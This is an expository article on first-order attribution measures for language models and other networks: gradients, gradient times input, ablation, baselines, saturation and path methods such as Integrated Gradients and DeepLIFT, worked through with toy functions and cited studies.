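# Saturation and Feature Interactions: What First-Order Sensitivity Measures Miss in Language Models

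## What does a first-order sensitivity measure tell you?

A first-order sensitivity measure helps explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring each input by how much the output changes when only that input changes. Researchers use such measures on language models to find out which words of a prompt a prediction depends on and which of the model's internal parts produce it. The measures mostly take little compute. They are exactly right on the simplest models but can be badly wrong on neural networks, and researchers have been proposing fixes for about a decade.

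### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a large table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token. The model first replaces every token in the prompt with its row from the table, which is called the token's embedding.

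The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Attention blocks carry information from one position in the text to another, feedforward blocks transform the information at each position, and every block adds its result to a running vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the last step. The model multiplies the final vector by a second table, the unembedding matrix, and gets one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

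$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, so a logit means something only in comparison with the others.

To attribute an output to tokens, a researcher first has to choose one number to explain. It can be the logit or probability of the predicted token, or the difference between two logits, to explain why the model prefers one word to another. For a longer answer, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sums the log probabilities of all its tokens. We call the chosen number $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ are the embeddings of the $n$ tokens in the prompt. An attribution gives each token a number for its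 share in $f(x)$.

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an example prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and stops just before listing his interests. The model assigns a score to the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". How much of that score comes from "Palm Coast", and how much from "lawyer"?

### Gradient, gradient times input, ablation

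The gradient is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input, taken at one point. Nobody can change a word by a hair, since the next token in the vocabulary is simply a different token, so researchers take the slopes with respect to the numbers in the embedding. Each token therefore gets a whole list of slopes, $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, one for every number in its embedding. A common way to boil the list down to one score is to take its length as a vector:

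$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jacobian Scopes* that this length measures the largest movement of the output that a tiny nudge of fixed size to the token's embedding could cause. They computed it for LLaMA-3.2, a family of open language models from Meta, on a text in which the model had to guess a person's politics. The logit for "liberal" was most sensitive to the token "Columbia", and the logit for "conservative" to "the South". These sensitivities are slopes, so they don't measure what the logit for "liberal" would have been without "Columbia" in the text.

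Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$GI_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Unlike a length, this score has a sign. A positive score counts as support for the output, a negative one as opposition.

Single-feature ablation needs no calculus. One replaces a single token's embedding with some stand-in $x'_i$, runs the model again and records the difference:

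$$A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Ablation often replaces a token with a vector of zeros. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that it takes $n+1$ runs of the model for $n$ tokens. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would need 10,001 runs, while one forward run and one backward pass give the gradient for every token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, still list ablation as a common approach, and reduce the compute it needs by training a substitute on a sample of ablations.

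Ablation makes a large change to a token and the gradient measures the effect of a tiny one, but both vary one token while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. In that sense, all three measures are first-order.

### A case where everything works

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy model of two investments. The capital after ten years is

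$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

and the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second. The total is 115,000 dollars. For ablation, let the stand-in be zero, meaning no investment.

| Measure | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Single-feature ablation | 105,000 | 10,000 |

The ablation row shows how much capital is lost when each investment is removed. Without the first, the capital falls from 115,000 to 10,000 dollars, a loss of 105,000. Without the second, it falls to 105,000, a loss of 10,000. Gradient times input gives the same two figures, which add up to the total. The gradient itself is in dollars gained per dollar invested, so it has to be multiplied by the amounts invested to match them. Because the slope never changes, the gradient predicts the effect of an extra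 dollar and of an extra million exactly.

Such agreement is special to linear models. Ancona and colleagues compared gradient times input, single-feature ablation and three related methods. They proved that when a group of features is removed, the members' scores add up to the actual change in output, for groups of every size, only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One of their text models, a very shallow network that classified the sentiment of film reviews, came close to behaving linearly, with each word contributing almost independently of its context. Transformers use attention to make each word's contribution depend on its context.

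### Local response and total contribution

The measures in the table appear to conflict. The second investment matters about ten times as much as the first by the gradient, but only about a tenth as much by the other two measures.

Both rankings are correct. The second investment ranks higher by local response, which is how much the output changes when an investment changes slightly from its current level, so a spare dollar should go there. The first ranks higher by total contribution, which is how much of the output is due to an investment having been made at all, so it accounts for more of the 115,000 dollars.

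The two questions are easy to confuse in a linear model because one coefficient settles both. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) even treats the distinction as disappearing for linear models. That is fair in the sense that anyone who knows the coefficient and the size of the input can work out either answer from the other.

This no longer holds when the model is nonlinear. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, where ablation replaces $x$ with 0. The slope at 3 is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, but ablation gives 9 because the output drops from 9 to 0. The slope correctly describes the local response, but gradient times input overstates the total contribution by a factor of two because the average slope between 0 and 3 is only 3.

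Liang and colleagues describe the same gap using tangents and secants. A tangent touches a curve at one point, and its slope is the gradient. A secant joins two points on the curve, and its slope is the change in output divided by the change in input. Their method explains how a model's score for a response changes when certain prompt tokens are missing. They use secant slopes throughout the network because derivatives taken at the original prompt generally cannot reconstruct a change of that size.

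The two notions have no settled names. Bastings and Filippova call them sensitivity and saliency. Ancona and colleagues call them local and global attribution, with "local" meaning the slope. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead calls the bare coefficient "global" and the coefficient times the input "local". Readers therefore need to check a paper's formula to know what it means by either word.

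Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that, in general, scores with one number per input cannot do both jobs. They considered functions made of linear pieces, which many neural networks are. They required that the scores stay the same wherever the model follows the same linear piece, as slopes do, and that the scores and the input together be enough to recover the output. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and a constant term, and $D$ scores cannot hold $D+1$ independent numbers.

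People who want an explanation usually want a feature's total contribution, but they only have enough compute for the gradient. The gradient is a reasonable substitute to the extent that the model is nearly linear between the original input and the input with the feature removed. You can't check this from the gradient alone.

### Compared with what?

Total contribution depends on what "absent" means. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from the idea that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A model needs an actual input to represent that absence, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding for text. In the ablation formula, $x'_i$ is the baseline's value for token $i$.

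Gradient times input also has a baseline. The general form is $\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$, and the usual version sets the baseline $x'_i$ to zero, so it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the investor would have put 50,000 dollars into the first investment in any case. Relative to that baseline, the investment's contribution is 1.05 times 50,000, or 52,500 dollars, which is half the earlier figure even though the gradient is still 1.05. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a different toy function to make the general point that two baselines can give different attributions for the same prediction, and both can be valid because they belong to different comparisons.

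Zero is a natural choice for money, but it's much less clear what should represent a missing word in text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which predict each token from the ones before it never learn to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as a lack of information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has a mask token that does mean "nothing known at this position". Most language models have no such token. Liang and colleagues substitute the token that normally marks the end of a text, which appears in the model's training data, though hardly ever in the middle of a sentence.

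Miglani and colleagues recommend a realistic replacement instead. In the prompt about Dave, they replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "Dave" with "Sarah". The sentence stays natural, but the score measures the effect of "Palm Coast" relative to "Seattle", which is narrower than the effect of naming a city at all. They also advise against replacing "Palm" alone, because the result would probably not be a city in Florida.

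These choices affect how far researchers can trust ablation as a check on the other measures. Bastings and Filippova warn that the output may drop because the altered text is strange rather than because the word is missing. An ablation score accurately measures how the model responded to the altered prompt, but the researcher has to judge whether that prompt fairly represents the word's absence.

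### The same measures inside the model

Researchers also use these formulas to score attention heads, feedforward blocks and single neurons. The component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs on a given prompt, replaces the word embedding, and the baseline is often the same component's activation on a different prompt. Ablation then becomes activation patching, in which researchers swap in the activation from the other prompt, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in output.

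The gradient version estimates the result of the swap without performing it. For component $c$, with activation $a_c(x)$ on the original prompt and $a_c(x')$ on the other, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

which is gradient times input with a baseline, up to a minus sign. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use the formula under its old name, and other researchers call it attribution patching. The attraction is again the price. Patching takes a separate run for each component, while Ferrando and colleagues count two forward runs and one backward pass for a gradient estimate that covers every connection between components.

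### Two ways to go wrong

A first-order measure can miss an important word when the output has levelled off. If a model is already as confident as it will get, a small change to the word that made it confident barely moves the score, so the gradient for that word is close to zero, and gradient times input usually is too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) call this saturation in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. Saturation can also hide the importance of an internal component.

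Features may also have an effect only in combination. The mild praise in "not bad" comes from the two words together, and a list with one score per word has no entry for the pair. In a visual example from Srinivas and Fleuret, a picture of a bicycle is still recognizable after losing any single pixel, but not after losing all the pixels that make up a wheel. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the separate effects. Miglani and colleagues note that ablation can miss interactions as easily as a gradient can, because it removes features one at a time.

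## Why can an important input have a gradient near zero?

An important input can have a gradient near zero because of saturation: the output has levelled off around the input's current value. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable, which has become the standard example:

$$F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, which many neural networks apply in their individual units, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When $x$ is below 1, the formula reduces to $F(x) = x$. When $x$ is 1 or more, the ReLU term is zero and $F$ stays at 1.

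When $x$ increases from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Because $x$ is the only input, it accounts for the whole rise. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

| $x$ | $F(x)$ | Gradient | Gradient times input | Ablation ($x$ replaced by 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

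Gradient times input matches ablation until $x$ reaches 1, then drops to zero, although the output is higher at $x = 1.1$ than at $x = 0.9$. Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom that rules this out. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

The zero gradient correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in $x$. Lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.9, or even to 1.1, leaves the output at 1. But the gradient doesn't measure the total contribution of $x$, so a zero doesn't mean that $x$ is unimportant. In this example, running the model once more at the baseline shows the discrepancy, because the output changes by 1 while the scores add up to 0.

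### Units past their threshold

A zero gradient can come from a single unit of a network. A ReLU has a gradient of zero for every negative input, but *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that an inactive ReLU can still carry information. In the paper's toy network, one ReLU has an activation of 2 on the baseline input and 0 on the actual input. The network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1, yet the gradient for both inputs is zero.

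Two other common functions, the sigmoid and tanh, are S-shaped and flatten at both ends. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, use them to control what stays in memory. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, so it was known which inputs mattered. One network checks whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao raised the number going into a tanh from 0.7 to 8, which cuts the slope of tanh from about 0.6 to less than a millionth. The network still classified strings the same way, but gradient times input now gave zero to every letter of "accb". For another network, which always correctly names the bracket needed to close a string, the gradient scores were zero on every input.

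Hao chose the weights, so we can't infer from these results how often trained networks end up in such a state. Smoother functions such as GELU, which is common in transformers, produce a milder version of the problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes regions where the slope is tiny rather than exactly zero.

Saturation can also give an important internal component a score of zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a hidden unit $y = 2x$ whose effect on the output stops growing once $y$ reaches 1. At $x = 1$, the unit's activation is 2 but its gradient is zero, so its gradient times activation is zero even though the output depends entirely on the unit.

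Ablation handles these one-variable cases, but it can also fail because of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both get an ablation score of zero. Their gradients are also zero.

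### The softmax at the output

The softmax that turns logits into probabilities is flat near its limits too. Let $p$ be the probability of the token we want to explain, $z$ its logit, and $S$ the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over the vocabulary, so that $p = e^{z}/S$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = \frac{e^{z} S - e^{z} e^{z}}{S^2} = p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Adding 0.1 to the logit raises the probability by about 0.025 at $p = 0.5$ but by only about 0.001 at $p = 0.99$.

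The probability also depends on the competing logits. Raising the logit of a competitor with probability $p_j$ lowers $p$ at the rate $p\,p_j$, and these rates add up to $p(1-p)$ as well. The whole gradient of the probability therefore contains the factor:

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The quantity $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds, which compares the token with all its competitors together and has no ceiling.

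| $p$ | Factor when explaining the probability | Factor when explaining the log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Taking the logarithm of a token's probability helps prevent near-zero gradients when the token is improbable, but hardly helps when the prediction is confident. For a single predicted token, switching between probability, log probability and log-odds multiplies every prompt word's gradient score by the same factor, so the ranking of the words doesn't change.

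The factor does matter when scores from several predictions are added together. Suppose an answer has two tokens, which the model predicts with probabilities 0.5 and 0.99. In the gradient of the summed log probability, the first token's term has a factor of 0.5 and the second's has a factor of 0.01, so the total mostly reflects the first token.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can reduce accuracy in a related task, tracing a model's answer back to the training documents behind it. They took gradients with respect to the model's weights rather than the words of a prompt, but the factor $1-p$ is the same. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. In a test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents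 with log probabilities and 35% with log-odds. It recovered all of them when the researchers also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The vanishing factor and averaging over uninformative tokens were therefore both large parts of the problem.

Many researchers explain the logit instead, because it is computed before the softmax and its gradient doesn't include the softmax factor. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended this for confident predictions in 2016, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) and *GAUGE* (2026) both do it for that reason. But a word that raises every logit equally gets credit for raising the target's, even though it changes no probabilities. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, most of it an arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary or takes the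 difference between two candidate tokens' logits. Both methods cancel the shared shift without bringing the softmax factor back into the scores.

Attention weights also come from a softmax, so they can saturate inside the model even when the researcher explains a logit.

### A whole network that levels off

The best-known evidence of saturation in trained networks comes from *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a 2016 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. They studied Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Inception labelled one photo "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. They scored each pixel by the size of its gradient, and most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it.

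To test whether the network relied on those areas, the researchers blacked them out and ran it again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need them. When the researchers computed the gradients for the altered image, most of the high-scoring pixels were still outside the camera. The gradients were correct as slopes, but nearly all were tiny, and a map that highlights the largest of many tiny slopes need not show what the prediction depends on.

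The researchers then looked for saturation directly. They multiplied every pixel value in an image by a number $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and plotted the probability of the top class. They did this for 30 randomly chosen images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. All 30 curves flattened, most from about $\alpha = 0.2$.

The final softmax can't be the only cause, because some curves flattened at probabilities well below 1, and the logits and intermediate layers flattened as well. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 neurons, the pattern of activations was almost the same as for the original image once $\alpha$ passed 0.6.

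A flat curve doesn't prove that each pixel has a tiny gradient, however. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at $\alpha = 1$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The sum can be near zero because every score is small or because large positive and negative scores cancel.

Cancellation does seem to happen with logits. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of test on 2,500 ImageNet images. On average, the logit completed 90% of its rise by an $\alpha$ of 0.28 in one network, 0.38 in a second and 0.49 in a third. In the plotted example, the gradient was smaller on the flat stretch than on the rise but stayed well above zero. Explaining a logit can therefore replace scores that are too small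 with large scores that add up to almost zero. This is a problem for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the whole path.

Saturation is also much weaker in some networks than in others. In a drug-screening network that Sundararajan and colleagues tested, the output flattened only after $\alpha$ reached about 0.9. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) found that gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients on a network that classifies handwritten digits, which they took to suggest that saturation was uncommon in that network.

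The 2016 paper also covers an LSTM language model for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Sundararajan and colleagues took 20 passages, scaled the embeddings of the first ten words by $\alpha$, and tracked the probability of the next word. All but one of the curves started near zero, varied in the middle, and flattened near $\alpha = 1$. The exception, where the next "word" was the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, started above zero.

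For the text "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The two methods scored the preceding words as follows:

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |

"More" is the obvious clue to "than", but its gradient score is slightly negative. The softmax factor at $p = 0.53$ is 0.249, almost its maximum, so the tiny scores must come from inside the network. In a second example, the model has to predict "ual", and the gradient score is higher for "after" than for an earlier "ual" in the same sentence.

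The evidence about language models is thin, with only 20 curves and two worked examples. The examples rely on a reader's sense of which word should matter, rather than a deletion test like the one for the camera. Still, the curves and examples show that the problem isn't confined to images.

### Does training cause the flatness?

Training adjusts a network by following gradients, so saturation should hinder it, as earlier research had found. Yet Inception was both accurate and saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that the gradients of important features are not saturated early in training and flatten only after the network has learned the features well, when the input is far from the point where the prediction would switch.

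The 2016 paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it. For the output softmax, it follows almost directly from arithmetic, because training pushes up the probability of the correct answer and $p(1-p)$ shrinks once $p$ passes 0.5. This can happen early in training. *Selective Output Smoothing Regularization* (2021) followed an image classifier through 300 passes over its training data. By the 50th pass, the classifier already gave the correct class a probability above 0.99 on more than 10,000 images, about a fifth of the total.

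The evidence for flatness deeper in the network is indirect. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) multiplied all the weights of several transformers by 1,000, which turns smooth functions such as tanh into near-steps, and compared the internal representations before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for two trained models, T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for a third, RoBERTa. Each was higher than for an untrained copy of the same model. The study didn't measure any input's gradient, but its results suggest that training pushes transformers towards step-like behaviour, and steps are flat almost everywhere.

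One result points against the hypothesis. *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (2018) tracked a network that predicts clicks on advertisements and found that its average gradient grew during training for all groups of input features. The paper links part of this growth to the network memorizing individual users, which made its predictions on new data worse. An average over a whole dataset could also hide flattening on the inputs that the network had learned best. A proper test would follow the gradients of features known to be important, on the same inputs, throughout training.

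## Does averaging gradients along a path solve saturation?

Averaging gradients along a path removes the false zeros that saturation causes, but it introduces other errors. The standard method is Integrated Gradients (IG), from the 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. IG averages gradients along the path from a baseline to the input. If the output differs between the two, it must change somewhere along that path, and the average includes the gradients from that part.

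### From baseline to input

IG moves from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line. The points on the line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.3$, every number in every embedding has covered 30% of the distance from its baseline value to its actual value. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at that point. By the chain rule, the slope of this curve is

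$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of a slope is the total change. Integrating both sides gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha}_{IG_i}$$

Each token's term in this sum is its IG score. The formula is the same as gradient times input with a baseline, except that it uses the average slope along the path instead of the slope at the input. The derivation shows that the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

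In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$IG_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)$$

Each point on the path requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

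The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a slope of 1 on the first half of the path from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$, and a slope of 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. Approximating the average slope with 5 points gives a score of 0.8, and using 25 points gives 0.96.

IG also works on the other toy functions that caused trouble earlier:

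| Function and input (baseline 0) | Gradient times input | Ablation | IG | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x^2$ at $x = 3$ | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, score of each input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, where ablation and the gradient both miss the inputs, IG splits the credit equally. Completeness also holds in the language-model example, where the four IG scores for "the shareholders claimed more" add up to 0.53, the probability of "than". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes how the same integral can score a model's internal parts.

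### A rule for sharing costs

The formula comes from economics, where Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Under their 1974 rule, each participant pays their demand multiplied by its marginal cost, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full amounts. IG applies this rule by treating the model's output as the cost and the input features as the demands.

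Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, meaning properties that any attribution should have. Besides completeness and the rule against false zeros, they ask for the following:

- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their insides differ.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, in which several models vote.
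- **Symmetry.** Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity. The straight line, which IG uses, is the only single path that also always preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) develops other sets of axioms that uniquely identify IG.

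The choice of path matters only when features interact. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the straight path gives each feature 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because raising $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is zero. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) state the general result in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* When the endpoints are fixed, changing the path only moves credit between features, and it doesn't change the attributions if the model has no interactions.

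If averages over several paths are allowed, the axioms don't determine how to divide a joint effect. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, IG gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is smaller all along the straight path. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which features can be added, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". With both methods, a single score per feature doesn't show the joint effect, which is why IG can also fail on exclusive-or.

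### DeepLIFT: one large step

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, avoids the flat region without following a path. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, then divides the change in each unit's output by the change in its input. It passes these ratios backwards through the network in place of gradients.

In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU's output falls by 1, from 1 at the baseline to 0 at $x = 2$, while its input falls by 2, from 1 to −1. The ratio of these changes is 0.5, whereas the ReLU's slope at $x = 2$ is 0. The two minus signs cancel, so $x$ also gets a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying that by the change of 2 in $x$ gives a score of 1, the same as IG.

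DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but it isn't implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that compute the same function:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, both networks output 1. DeepLIFT's ratios give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

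### When the flat stretch dominates

One might expect the flat part of the path to add little to IG's average. In their 2020 study, Miglani and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers. For each image, they located the point $\alpha^*$ where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and split the integral there:

$$IG_i = \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^{\alpha^*} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha}_{\text{unsaturated part}} + \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_{\alpha^*}^{1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha}_{\text{saturated part}}$$

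By completeness, the scores in the unsaturated part sum to 90% of the rise in the logit, and those in the saturated part sum to 10%. To compare the sizes of the scores regardless of sign, the researchers took the norm (vector length) of each part's scores. On Inception-v3, the saturated part's norm was about 2.5 times the unsaturated part's. The ratio was still 1.6 when they moved the split to 99% of the rise.

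The two parts also highlighted different pixels. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.26. The full IG scores had a similarity of 0.88 with the saturated part and 0.63 with the unsaturated part, so they mostly reflected the part of the path where the output hardly changed.

Large scores can come from a flat stretch because flatness only requires the scores to cancel. Consider

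$$f = \min(1,\, 2x_1 + 2x_2) + 3x_1 - 3x_2$$

at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. Along the straight path $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay equal, so the last two terms cancel. The output rises to 1 by $\alpha = 0.25$ and then stays there, but the slopes on the flat stretch are 3 and −3.

| Part of the path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
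| $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Whole path | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

The flat part again has about 2.5 times the norm of the rising part, but its scores aren't noise, since removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ raises it by 3. A large contribution from the flat part is therefore not necessarily an error, and we can tell whether it is informative only by testing the model.

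Miglani and colleagues ran such a test by deleting pixels in steps of 10%, once starting from the highest-scoring and once from the lowest-scoring, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better matches what the network relies on.

| Network | Unsaturated part | Saturated part | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
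| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

The saturated part ranked pixels worst on all three networks, and including it made IG worse than the unsaturated part alone. It also changed the most when the researchers added slight noise to the image. Still, its area was well above zero, so it held some information.

Explaining a probability instead of a logit can reduce the problem. The softmax factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradients on the flat stretch when $p$ is close to 1, which is the same effect that makes a plain gradient miss important words. It doesn't help when the probability levels off at a lower value.

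### Cutting or reweighting the path

The simplest fix, which Miglani and colleagues call Split IG, uses only the unsaturated part of the path. The scores then add up to 90% of the change in output, or another share the user picks.

Integrated Decision Gradients replaces the sharp cut with a gradual weighting. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply the gradient at each point by the slope of the output curve there:

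$$IDG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Where the curve is flat, $g'(\alpha)$ is zero, so the gradients there get no weight. Integrated Decision Gradients also places more of its sample points where the output changes quickly. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, it beat IG, Split IG and two methods with curved paths in all twelve comparisons. One test on ResNet-101 deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and averaged the remaining probability, so lower was better. IG scored 0.181, Split IG 0.148 and Integrated Decision Gradients 0.108.

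With this gain, the method loses completeness. Its scores sum to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\, d\alpha$, which generally differs from the change in output, so they can rank features but don't divide the output among them. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the sum is 2 instead of 1. Walker and colleagues argue that completeness holds as long as the output never falls along the path, but it never falls in this example.

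Both repairs also assume that gradients on a flat stretch are uninformative. In the toy function with cancelling terms, Split IG would give $x_2$ a score close to zero, although removing $x_2$ changes the output by 3.

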